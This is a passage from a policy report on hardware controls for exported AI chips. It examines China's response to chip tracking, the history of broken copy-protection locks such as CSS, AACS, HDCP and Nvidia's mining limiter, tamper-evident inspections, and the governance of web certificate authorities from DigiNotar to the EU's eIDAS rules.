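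Nvidia faced fines of at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000, a trivial sum for the company. The greater danger was a formal security review like the one China opened into the US memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023. Micron failed the review 51 days later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

### What China has bought since

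Within two weeks, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese officials had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work. In November 2025, Beijing reportedly told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

In January 2026 the United States began considering, case by case, exports of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make that year. Buyers would have to identify the companies using the chips and disclose anyone using them remotely. Beijing reportedly approved only some imports, sometimes required companies to buy Chinese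 chips as well under a "70:30" ratio, and warned them not to buy foreign chips unless strictly necessary.

After the US Commerce Department tightened access to overseas data centres in November 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving parts of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) on Nvidia chips and may redirect up to half of that. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip unit, and ByteDance on its own chips. None has settled on a final amount, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

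Chinese factories can't keep up with this demand, so American hardware is still hard to replace, even for buyers who distrust it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has also suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers because of US rules, so even a Chinese-designed chip may depend on a factory that Washington can influence. Tencent expects to spend less overall in 2027 than in 2026. The AI developer Moonshot warned that losing overseas computing could lengthen the time between its major models from six months to more than a year.

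### Would control drive buyers away?

Critics of on-chip controls argue that buyers will look elsewhere if the United States can check or restrict chips after selling them. CSIS compares this to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because its software gives the United States control over it. CSIS also says that European and Asian companies used privacy to market alternatives to Clipper, and that chipmakers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could do the same now.

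The F-35 comparison is weaker than it looks because CSIS also mentions rising costs, and a country that rejects the F-35 can buy another capable fighter. None of those four countries sells AI chips on anything like Nvidia's scale. Huawei is a more realistic alternative, but most buyers who switched to its chips would depend on a different foreign government instead.

Tencent and the others fear losing access altogether, so their budget changes don't show that tracking drives buyers away. The United States was able to threaten that access with a rule on data centres, without any special feature in the chips. But the episode does support Anderson's broader point about dependence.

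Tang and Tran argue that detailed checks on customers give foreign governments a counterintelligence reason to want their own computing. Each new check could therefore shorten the period in which China relies on American chips and Washington gains influence from that reliance.

An expiring licence is the proposed control closest to Anderson's button. A location check may matter much more to an army than to a hospital. But the Chinese regulator mentioned tracking and remote shutdown in the same sentence, so American assurances that a mechanism only reports location may not convince a government that already expects the worst.

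### A tracked chip or no chip

Supporters mainly reply that officials who can track chips may approve exports they would otherwise block. That could lower $p$, the chance of a cut-off in the comparison above. CSIS, despite its doubts about mandates, recommends easier access to US technology for companies that volunteer for verification.

Accepting checks in exchange for supplies is worth more to a buyer if the rules last. Washington eased one route for Chinese companies in January 2026 and tightened another in November, so a buyer could reasonably doubt that accepting checks now would guarantee supplies later. Beijing also limited imports that Washington was willing to license, so the seller can't fully control the outcome.

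China was also replacing American technology long before anyone proposed tracking AI chips. Its Trusted Cryptography Module dates from 2007, and ZDNet reported on a state-funded operating system in January 2014, four months before the Windows 8 exclusion, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chinese operating system set for autumn debut*. Tang and Tran see no sign that H200 sales have changed this policy. A Heritage Foundation commentary, covered in EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026), argues that Beijing wants to push Nvidia out eventually but needs its chips for now.

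If that is right, Nvidia would eventually lose most of the Chinese sales threatened by tracking anyway, though tracking could make it lose them sooner. CSIS says that Beijing used earlier export controls to justify investing heavily in the Chinese chipmakers Biren and Moore Threads. China's plans are also little guide to what Germany or Malaysia would do, since neither has a domestic equivalent of Huawei.

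### Could both sides trust the same hardware?

Another reply is to build controls that no single country runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting every party monitor the supply chain of flexHEG, the open-source guard processor beside the AI chip. The power to set its rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. A developer could also use flexHEG to let another country run a powerful model privately while preventing that country from copying the model or removing its safeguards.

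TPM 2.0 is a modest precedent, since China could adopt a shared specification while using its own algorithms and manufacturers. But this arrangement is much easier with a one-dollar chip than with an AI processor that only a few factories in the world can make.

Sharing control among several states also doesn't remove the ability to shut the chips down. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guard processor might block its AI chip unless the processor receives regular firmware updates, for example every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then stop the chips by refusing to sign. If five states share that power and an update needs all five signatures, any one state can shut everything down. If an update needs three signatures, a shutdown takes three refusals. If it needs only two, a shutdown takes four refusals, but any two states can impose new rules on the rest. Petrie and colleagues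 also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible basic rules. Such a guarantee would probably reassure a foreign hospital more than a vote on updates would.

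## Circumvention: how long the locks held and what followed

Dividing control of an AI chip among several governments achieves little if the chip's owner can bypass that control. Film studios, Intel and Nvidia have all relied on locks meant to hold against the person who bought the machine, and five of those locks failed.

| Lock | Launched | Failed | Who broke it, and why | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
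| CSS, on DVDs | 1997 | September 1999 | A Norwegian teenager and two others, to play DVDs on Linux | Lawsuits |
| AACS, on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs | April 2006 | December 2006 for single films, February 2007 for every disc | Hobbyists, then a company selling copying software | New keys, several of which failed within days |
| HDCP, on cables to screens | 2000 | September 2010 | A group who say they made money from it | Legal threats and a second version |
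| Nvidia's mining limiter | February 2021 | March 2021 by accident, May 2022 in full | Nvidia itself, then makers of mining software, for profit | Redesigned cards, then withdrawal |
| Intel's SGX enclaves | 2015 | From 2017 | Academic researchers, to test them | Fixes, then removal from consumer processors in 2021 |

These cases overrepresent failures, because a lock that breaks gets more attention than one that holds. The locks on some recent consoles and phones have held for years.

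### DVDs and the discs that followed

The film studios did not release films on DVD until they had copy protection they trusted. Electronics and computer companies developed the Content Scramble System (CSS) for them in mid-1996, according to *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (Newman, 2001), a US appeal court ruling on what followed when CSS was broken. Player makers paid a fee for the keys and promised to keep them secret. The first discs went on sale in 1997, and CSS was broken about two and a half years later.

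Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, defeated CSS, the encryption on DVDs, in September 1999 with two people he had met online. No licensed player existed for Linux, and Johansen told the United States District Court (2000) in New York that they had wanted to make one. Their program, DeCSS, also let anyone copy a film to a hard disk, and hundreds of websites soon posted it. Johansen also testified that Norwegian shops were removing another of the industry's restrictions for customers by altering DVD players before sale to play discs from anywhere in the world. DVD sales still grew for years, and the trial court found only indirect evidence that DeCSS had increased piracy.

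For the next generation of discs, the studios expected occasional breaks and planned for them. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) let them revoke a leaked player key, so that new discs would not play on that player until its owner installed an update. In December 2006 a programmer using the name muslix64, reportedly angry that a legally bought film wouldn't play on an older monitor, released a program that could copy individual films. According to Stereophile's *AACS*, the licensing body replied on 24 January 2007 that the problem was limited to "specific implementations", meaning particular players rather than AACS itself. Three weeks later a hobbyist called Arnezami published a key that opened every disc then on sale, as the security writer Bruce Schneier reported in *More AACS Cracking* (2007).

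The first real test of revocation came in May 2007. *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), from Princeton's technology policy centre, explains that the licence promised player makers 90 days' notice before a revocation. The first discs to reject the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May, but on 17 May SlySoft, an Antiguan company that sold copying software, updated its product to copy them. SlySoft had apparently broken another player in secret and waited until the studios had revoked every key they knew about.

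The 90 days mattered more than the quality of the encryption. If attackers need $a$ days to break each new version and the studios need 90 days to replace it, the newest discs are safe for this share of the time:

$$\frac{a}{a + 90}$$

A version released in April 2008 lasted five days before someone published its keys. At that rate, the studios would be ahead about 5% of the time. To be ahead half the time, they needed each version to last 90 days. Two versions from autumn 2008 lasted about six months, so revocation had some value, but it depended on attackers being slow.

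Honest owners had to install updates because of this race. A reader of the Princeton CITP post found an insert in a Blu-ray box set that warned, without mentioning copy protection, that the player might need new firmware "to ensure the best possible viewing experience".

### A master key that hardly anyone noticed

Intel's High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen and checks that both devices are licensed. In 2001, Crosby and colleagues warned that outsiders could work out the master key used to generate all the device keys. Someone posted the master key online in September 2010. Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol* dates the first reports to 14 September and Intel's confirmation to the 16th.

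The headline was probably wrong that the key was stolen. 38C3's *The master key* (2024), the programme entry for a talk at a German hacker congress, says the speakers derived the key themselves, using public information and "cheapish hardware", and made money in the process. The account is their own and came 14 years later, but it fits the 2001 warning.

Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* judged that HDCP had failed as a security system, because anyone with the master key could now make unlicensed devices that passed as licensed ones. Revoking a key would not help, because the same person could make another. Yet the article predicted that consumers would notice very little, and it seems to have been right. A report quoted in Schneier's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010) pointed out that copying films this way would take custom hardware, whereas DeCSS ran on an ordinary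 PC. Cablefax's *The High Def Security Crack* found that many people expected legal and technical barriers to keep HDCP in use. Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012) still assumed that its readers' televisions used the broken version, although a replacement with standard encryption already existed.

### Two locks on processors

Nvidia's mining limiter is the closest precedent for an AI chip that slows down when its owner breaks a rule. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards, Nvidia launched a card that ran at about half speed when it detected mining of Ethereum, the main currency mined on such cards. Nvidia wanted the cards to reach gamers and sold miners a separate product. Nvidia said owners could not remove the limiter.

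About three weeks later, Nvidia mistakenly removed the mining limiter in a test version of its own driver software. In May 2021 it began selling redesigned cards with a new limiter. By August, developers of mining software had brought the restricted cards to about 70% of an unrestricted card's speed, and they reached full speed in May 2022, about a year after the redesigned cards went on sale. Ethereum ended mining that September, and Nvidia reportedly dropped the limiter a month later. The limiter must have reduced miners' income somewhat, but graphics cards stayed scarce and expensive through 2021, so gamers probably gained little.

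Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) set aside a protected area, called an enclave, inside a PC's main processor. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Intel designed SGX for uses such as desktop DRM, in which the expected attacker is the machine's owner. Official software for playing 4K Blu-ray discs on a PC required SGX. Researchers published the first attacks in 2017 and showed in 2018 that they could read an enclave's contents. Intel issued fixes, but researchers found in 2022 that vulnerable machines were still passing attestation months after the flaws became public.

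Intel dropped SGX from new consumer processors in 2021 but kept it for servers. Unmitigated Risk attributes this more to weak demand than to the attacks, since desktop DRM was too small a market to sustain the technology. The people who lost most were those who had bought 4K drives and discs, because the official player software would not play the discs on newer PCs.

### Break once, run everywhere

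A class break is a single successful attack that defeats every device of the same design. People who work on copy protection call this "break once, run everywhere" because one skilled person does the hard part and everyone else downloads the result. With other attacks, somebody has to repeat the work on every device.

In about two months, attacks on AACS went from unlocking one film at a time to unlocking all the discs with a single key. Princeton CITP called the early attacks cumbersome because somebody had to obtain each film on disc and publish a separate key for it. Arnezami's key worked on all the discs because of a quirk in how the licensing body had chosen its keys.

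Giving every device its own key limits the damage from one leaked key, but it doesn't help much if the device's design is flawed. One reader of the Princeton CITP post pointed out that AACS had room for about two billion sets of player keys, so the studios could in principle have revoked a single player. Another reader replied that anyone who had broken one player could break another of the same model, which would force the studios to revoke the whole line. AI chips also have individual keys, and they come in far fewer models than disc players.

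Some invented figures show how much the type of attack matters. Suppose an AI chip costs \$30,000, and escaping a control is worth an extra \$10,000 to its owner. A software class break costs \$5 million to develop and \$10 per chip to install. A physical attack costs \$500,000 to develop and \$4,000 in labour per attempt, and it ruins one chip in five. Each success then takes 1.25 attempts on average, which comes to \$5,000 in labour and \$7,500 in ruined chips. If $F$ is the development cost, $c$ the cost of each success and $N$ the number of chips unlocked, the average cost per unlocked chip is

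$$\frac{F}{N} + c.$$

| | Class break | Chip-by-chip attack |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | \$5 million | \$500,000 |
| Cost of each success | \$10 | \$12,500 |
| Average cost for 100 chips | \$50,010 | \$17,500 |
| Average cost for 10,000 chips | \$510 | \$12,550 |
| When a \$10,000 gain covers it | From 501 chips | Never |

The physical attack could still pay for itself if the attacker got better at it. An attacker who ruins only one chip in ten spends about \$7,800 per success and breaks even at about 225 chips. A government that wants 100 chips for a weapons programme may not care about the \$10,000 at all, and for a batch that small the physical attack is much cheaper than the other.

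### Law as a second lock

Copyright owners also had legal protection under Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998. It bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It separately bans supplying tools designed to get round access controls or copy controls. Copyright owners can sue, and the Act also provides for criminal penalties.

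Newman lists several exceptions in the Act, including reverse engineering to make programs work together and some encryption research. Every three years the Librarian of Congress also exempts people whom the ban would otherwise prevent from making lawful use of a work. These exemptions have covered unlocking phones, testing security and repairing tractors, and in 2024 the Librarian added the repair of commercial kitchen equipment, such as restaurant ice cream machines. But the Librarian's exemptions lift only the ban on circumvention itself, so it can be legal for a farmer to get past the lock on a tractor but illegal for anyone to sell the farmer a tool for doing it.

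The Act did not stop people from breaking the locks. CSS failed less than a year after the Act passed. The studios wrote to many of the websites that had posted DeCSS, but only some took it down. In January 2000 a court ordered Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, to remove the program from his site. Corley obeyed but kept linking to other copies and called this "electronic civil disobedience". The court then banned the links too, and the appeal court upheld the order in 2001. Volunteers still maintain free software for decrypting DVDs and released a new version in July 2026.

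The law also had little reach outside the United States. Norway prosecuted Johansen under its own laws and lost twice. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the appeal court accepted that people might use DeCSS unlawfully but found this insufficient to convict him because the program also had a lawful use. EDRi's *Norway* (2004) reports that the prosecutors gave up in January 2004. SlySoft kept selling its software from Antigua until 2016, and a successor soon took over.

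Section 1201 did seem to work against established companies. In 2009 a US court stopped the software company RealNetworks from selling a program that copied DVDs, and RealNetworks later paid \$4.5 million to settle. Princeton CITP's *HDCP* argued that HDCP's encryption was so weak that it probably existed only as "a hook on which to hang lawsuits". Intel's response to the leaked master key supports that reading. According to TechSpot's *Intel*, the company said that several hundred licensees would go on using HDCP, and that the DMCA offered remedies against anyone who sold a device based on the leak.

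The threat of lawsuits also discouraged people from reporting weaknesses. In 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson said he had broken HDCP but would not publish the details because he feared the DMCA. Other researchers published similar findings that year, so his silence probably did little to protect HDCP. Nobody can know when the locks would have been broken without the DMCA, but the law seems to have kept copying tools out of mainstream shops much better than it kept them off the internet.

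A law against circumvention may be more useful for AI chips than it was for films. A teenager could post DeCSS from home, but a company running 10,000 AI chips needs a building, a power supply, staff and future deliveries from Nvidia, all of which it could lose. Section 1201 may not fit, since it protects copyrighted works, and US courts refused in 2004 to extend it to garage door openers and printer cartridges. Congress could create a separate offence, but that would hardly deter a buyer whose own government wants the chips unlocked. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that hardware controls may be most valuable where nobody can rely on the law.

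### When the owner is the attacker

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than \$1,000 of equipment can defeat its attestation, including that of Nvidia GPUs (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*). Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, meaning it does not claim to protect against them. AMD takes the same view.

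Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, answered that enclaves are supposed to guard against physical access, since they are meant to shut out the company running the server. Rob Stubbs, a reader who gave the makers' side in the comments, sees the main benefit as protection from malicious software on the same machine. Stubbs thinks protecting a whole server from physical attack would take special casings like those around the dedicated devices that banks use to store keys.

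Which of them is right depends on the customer. A hospital that rents chips from a large cloud company mostly has to worry about hackers and other tenants, and the cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect. Under an export rule, the suspected attacker is the chips' owner, who also employs the guards. Ansari quotes a RAND finding that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". In a sense, the AI proposals return to the problem SGX started with, a machine whose owner is the expected attacker, but the attacker now stands to gain much more than a copy of a film.

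### Seals and inspectors

Designers can aim for less than perfect protection. O'Gara and colleagues define four terms that people often blur together:

- Tamper-proof hardware can't be altered by any attacker who matters, given their skills and budget.
- Tamper-resistant hardware costs too much for some of those attackers to alter, but not all.
- Tamper-evident hardware doesn't stop an attack, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that one has happened.
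- Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys.

Tamper-respondent hardware has been on sale for decades. Unmitigated Risk describes a security module that IBM sold from the late 1990s, which wiped its keys if someone opened it, drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off far more heat and technicians need to reach them for repairs. False alarms are also a problem, because if each chip had one every 100 years, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about two a week, and each one might wipe a chip's keys in the middle of a training run.

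Ansari argues for combining tamper evidence with inspections, because different attackers call for different defences. A company trying to avoid licence fees will mostly look for software weaknesses, and properly enforced signed firmware can deal with many of those. A well-funded criminal group might physically attack selected chips. A government laboratory could probably defeat any individual chip, but not thousands of them one at a time. A control therefore has to make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and ensure that tampering by a government leaves detectable traces.

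Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors put seals on nuclear material and come back to check them. They don't need to check everything. If an owner has altered a fraction $f$ of the chips and inspectors examine $n$ chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is roughly

$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and the owner has altered 100 of them. Inspectors who examine a random sample of 300 have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, assuming they always recognise tampering. If the owner has altered only ten, the chance falls to about 26%, but ten chips are not much use for training an advanced model.

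Tamper evidence works only on owners who mind getting caught, however. O'Gara and colleagues use Aarne and colleagues' distinction between covert attackers, who will spend a lot but want to stay hidden, and open ones, who don't care who finds out. A government that has signed a treaty is likely to be covert, while a smuggler's customer has little reason to hide tampering because no inspector will ever visit. Tamper evidence therefore suits an agreement between governments much better than it suits export enforcement.

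Seals also don't reveal flaws that existed before they were applied, so sabotage in design or manufacturing could cause a class break while leaving every seal intact. Ansari considers such sabotage a more serious threat from governments than attacks on finished chips, since one hidden change could affect an entire production run.

### An unlocked chip is still one chip

In one respect, the history of DRM makes the prospects for AI chips look worse than they are. A lock on a film has to hold everywhere because a single unprotected copy can supply the whole world, but an unlocked chip can't be copied. If smugglers unlock 1,000 chips out of 100,000, the control still works on the other 99%. Someone who wanted to reach the EU's training threshold within a month would have to unlock about 10,000 H100s.

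In another respect it makes them look better. Johansen and muslix64 were hobbyists who wanted to watch films. At \$30,000 each, 10,000 chips cost \$300 million, so an owner could spend 1% of that, or \$3 million, on breaking a control with little effect on its budget. The control would also have to last as long as the chips stayed useful. If that is five years, only one of the five locks, HDCP, lasted long enough, and researchers had published its weakness within about a year.

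The comparison also fails for leaked information. A program that removes a limiter can spread as fast as DeCSS did. A chip's signing key is information too, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner might copy one and use it to send false reports. If a verifier accepts any genuine key, someone with one stolen key could sign reports for any number of machines. The central registry that IAPS recommends would help by tying each key to one chip, so that a second chip with the same key would look suspicious.

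Chipmakers can fix some flaws with new firmware, and they can require the update before providing support or more chips. An owner who never expected support can stay on the old version, much as AACS discs already in people's homes could still be decrypted after the studios changed the keys. If somebody trains a forbidden model on unlocked chips, even a perfect fix the next month doesn't undo the training, because the finished model is a file that can be copied as easily as a film.

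## Who holds the signing keys: the record of web certificates

Someone who copies the signing key out of one AI chip can send false reports in that chip's name. The company that certifies all the chips, or anyone who broke into its systems, could certify any number of fake chips. Web certificates offer the best evidence on what keeps a signing authority honest once everyone depends on it, because websites have relied on such authorities for about 30 years.

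Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s, introduced the certificates so that people would feel safe typing card numbers into online shops. Because any authority on a browser's list can vouch for any website, an attacker only has to break into the worst one. Suppose a browser accepts 100 authorities, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. The chance that at least one of them fails that year is

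$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

### DigiNotar's false certificates

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, legally binding signatures and government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch government, reconstructs how an intruder broke into its systems. The intruder entered the outer part of the network on 17 June 2011, reached the signing servers two weeks later and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July. It revoked the false certificates it knew about and hired a security firm, but did not warn the public. By the end of the month, it believed it had contained the problem.

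On 28 August someone posted a false certificate for google.com that DigiNotar had missed. An Iranian Gmail user had seen a warning in Chrome, which had a built-in list of the certificate authorities that Google used. Most other websites had no such protection.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates and said there could be more. The attackers used the false Google certificate to impersonate Google to computers at 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This probably let the attackers read people's email and collect their passwords. Several people can share an address, so the number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of people affected.

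The investigators could not produce a complete list of the fraudulent certificates because the intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which were kept on servers the intruder controlled. Browser makers therefore couldn't block only the bad certificates and had to reject everything from DigiNotar, including the certificates the Dutch government used for its own websites. The government appointed a manager to run the company, and Microsoft, at the government's request, waited a week before releasing its update to reject the certificates in the Netherlands.

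IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that DigiNotar's parent company, VASCO, had said the breach would have little material impact. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy in September 2011. The Register's *DigiNotar goes titsup* (2011) blamed its secrecy as much as the break-in. But secrecy must have looked attractive in July, because DigiNotar's customers were Dutch organisations, while most of the people at risk were Iranians who had never heard of it.

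### Certificate Transparency, step by step

Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency largely in response to DigiNotar. It moves the record of what an authority has signed out of the authority's hands:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several public logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate, usually within 24 hours.
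3. The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate and signs it.
4. The browser checks the authority's signature and looks for timestamps from logs it accepts. Chrome requires at least two, and rejects the certificate if they are missing.
5. Website owners, researchers and anyone else can search the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued.

The logs are append-only, meaning that the operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without outsiders finding out. The log hashes its certificates in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. For four certificates with hashes $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, leaving out some details, the final hash is

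$$R = H(H(a \,\|\, b) \,\|\, H(c \,\|\, d)).$$

The log's operator signs $R$ and publishes it. To prove that $c$ is in the log, the operator supplies $d$ and $H(a \,\|\, b)$, from which anyone can recompute $R$. Such a proof takes about $\log_2 n$ hashes for a log of $n$ certificates, so for a billion certificates it is 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's, and an operator who had deleted something could not produce one.

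*EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chrome and other major browsers have required the logs since 2018. Firefox followed in 2025. Had this system been in place when DigiNotar was breached, browsers would have rejected the intruder's Google certificate unless it was logged, and Google could have spotted it in the logs within a day or so. Detection actually took about seven weeks.

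The logs don't stop authorities from issuing bad certificates, and they help only if someone reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for an address belonging to the internet company Cloudflare without Cloudflare's permission. Anyone could see them in the logs, but Cloudflare noticed only in September 2025. Microsoft was the only major browser maker that accepted Fina's certificates, which limited the risk.

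### Dropping Symantec and Entrust

Outsiders soon used the logs to catch a much bigger authority, Symantec, issuing unauthorised certificates. In 2015 Google found that a Symantec subsidiary had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Symantec called it a test and dismissed the employees responsible. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more unauthorised certificates in the logs, and Symantec turned out to have let partner companies issue certificates with little supervision. Google said at least 30,000 certificates were doubtful, while Symantec said only 127 were wrong.

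Symantec was much harder to drop than DigiNotar. By Google's count, it had issued over 30% of the valid certificates on the web in 2015, so rejecting them overnight would have made a large part of the web unusable. Chrome phased them out instead, the older ones in April 2018 and the rest that October. Symantec lost its position as an authority, but its size gave it time and a good price for the business, which it sold to a rival, DigiCert, for \$950 million and a stake in DigiCert.

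In 2024, Entrust lost its status as a trusted certificate issuer in Chrome, although it had no known break-in. It had issued about 26,000 certificates that broke a fairly minor rule, then delayed revoking them, partly to spare its customers the trouble. After several such incidents, Google decided that Entrust wasn't keeping its promises to improve. From that November, Chrome rejected new Entrust certificates but accepted existing ones until they expired. Entrust sold its public certificate business a few months later.

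Removal has since become fairly routine. In 2025 Google dropped Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock over "a pattern of compliance failures", as quoted by The Stack. The cut-off applied only to certificates issued after 31 July, according to Google's notice. In 2026 Chrome's staff reported that seven certificates belonging to the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional broke the rules. Firmaprofesional couldn't correct them, so it used a public report on Mozilla's bug tracker to ask browser makers to remove its top-level certificate.

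A cut-off date makes removing an authority less disruptive, because websites have until their certificates expire to find another one. The cut-off works only if the authority can't lie about dates, and in 2016 Mozilla found that the Chinese authority WoSign had backdated certificates to get round an earlier deadline. Chrome can instead judge a certificate's age by the timestamps from the logs, which the authority doesn't control.

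### Kazakhstan's national certificate

Late in 2015 Kazakhstan announced that internet users would have to install a "national security certificate" that would let the state read their encrypted traffic. It also asked Mozilla to add the state's certificate authority to Firefox's list of trusted authorities, and Mozilla declined. In July 2019 internet providers in the capital told customers to install the certificate themselves. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that someone was intercepting connections to at least 37 sites, including Google and Facebook.

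Kazakhstan's government stopped after about three weeks and called it a test. Google, Mozilla and Apple then made their browsers reject the certificate, even on computers whose owners had installed it. The government tried again with a new certificate in December 2020, and the same three companies, joined by Microsoft, blocked it in less than two weeks.

Browsers normally accept any certificate that a device's owner adds, and many companies use this to inspect traffic on their office networks. In this case the browser makers overruled the owners, but they probably protected them too. As with Schoen's secret ballot, there was little point in punishing people for refusing to install the certificate, because it no longer worked even for those who had installed it.

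### Article 45 of the EU's eIDAS regulation

The European Union tried to use legislation to change whom browsers trust. Its 2014 eIDAS regulation on electronic identity created "qualified" website certificates. These name the company or person behind a site and come from authorities that EU governments supervise. Few websites outside financial services adopted them. In 2021 the European Commission proposed a revised Article 45 that would require browsers to recognise them.

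The objections peaked in November 2023, when negotiators had nearly settled the text. Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Rules for Digital Identities and Trust Services Face Backlash* (2023) reports that 504 scientists and researchers from 39 countries signed an open letter against it. Mozilla warned that any EU government could issue certificates and use them to spy on people across the Union. Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) objected that browsers could no longer enforce some of their security requirements. Internet Governance Project (2023) said the change moved the decision about whom to trust from browsers to governments.

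Supporters thought browser makers should not be the only ones with a say. European Signature Dialog (2023), which defended the proposal, complained of "no recourse or oversight to browsers' decisions". The blogger Bozho, in *eIDAS 2.0, QWACs And The Security Of The Web*, thought both sides had valid arguments, because the browser makers were responsible for security but were also private American organisations deciding which European certificate authorities could do business.

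The European Union adopted the final text in April 2024. It requires browsers to recognise qualified certificates and display the identity in them, and Article 45 bars further mandatory requirements for them. A browser maker may act against a certificate if it has "substantiated concerns" about a security breach or loss of integrity, but must notify the authorities. If the national supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it must ask the browser maker to stop.

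Under these rules, a browser maker could still have acted against DigiNotar immediately. But Entrust's record of revoking certificates slowly might not have counted as a breach, so browser makers could find it harder to remove a qualified authority for similar conduct. Government approval would have been a poor substitute for the browser makers' judgement, since DigiNotar was already issuing accredited qualified certificates when the intruder got in.

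The critics won an important concession. An introductory passage in the regulation preserves browsers' freedom to secure connections in the way they consider most appropriate. In a statement attached to the European Parliament's *European Digital Identity Framework* (2024), the Commission says that browsers must support the certificates only for displaying the owner's identity and can keep their own security policies.

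The technical standards reflect this. A site can secure the connection with a qualified certificate, but then the authority that issued it must be on both the browser's list and a government's. Or the site can secure the connection with an ordinary certificate and attach a separate qualified one for identity. Either way, a government can't use Article 45 to make browsers trust an authority of its choice for encrypting connections.

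The European Commission adopted those standards in December 2025 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025), and they apply from 6 January 2027. Firefox has supported the certificates since version 153, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). Chrome's developers added the EU's lists of approved authorities, noting in Chromium's *Populate EUTL in TrustStoreChrome* that the law required it.

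The argument isn't quite over. In *eIDAS Implementing Act* (2025), the German industry association Bitkom said that qualified authorities should not also have to be on the browsers' own lists, but it supported logging qualified certificates publicly once Europe has its own logs. The benefit to users may be small. Browsers used to display company names for a similar type of certificate. Dikshit and colleagues note that all the major browsers had stopped by 2020, after studies found that this helped users little, though some people dispute those studies.

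### Who checks the browser makers?

The browser makers could correct Symantec because outsiders had found the evidence in public logs, without needing Symantec's help. Symantec's customers could also get certificates elsewhere. Since 2015 the non-profit Let's Encrypt has issued them free and automatically, so a website can often switch to another certificate authority in minutes. The browser makers were also separate companies that could remove Symantec with a software update, and their users would have blamed them for leaving a dangerous authority in place.

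This arrangement gives Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla a great deal of power. Chrome alone accounts for about two-thirds of web browsing, so an authority that Chrome rejects can't sell many certificates, whatever the other three decide. Google also runs its own certificate authority, several of the logs and some of the world's most visited websites. It could in principle hold a rival authority to a stricter standard than its own.

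The browser makers can also set rules that the authorities oppose. In 2019 a joint forum of authorities and browser makers voted down a proposal to shorten certificate lifetimes to about 13 months. Apple imposed that limit anyway in 2020, and the rest of the industry had to follow. Google is now preparing the terms under which authorities will issue certificates that resist quantum computers.

So far, the browser makers have mostly used this power against authorities that broke published rules, and they have explained their reasons publicly. But an authority has no formal way to appeal, and Dikshit and colleagues point out that no specific regulation covers this system. European Signature Dialog had identified a real gap, but letting governments decide would have weakened the check that caught Symantec.

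A government that dislikes the system can also build its own. After Western sanctions in 2022, several foreign authorities stopped issuing certificates to Russian sites, including those of large banks. Russia set up a state authority, which the main Western browsers don't accept, and told people to use Russian browsers that accept it. The state can now issue a certificate for any website, and those browsers will trust it.

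### Content credentials and Nikon's revocation

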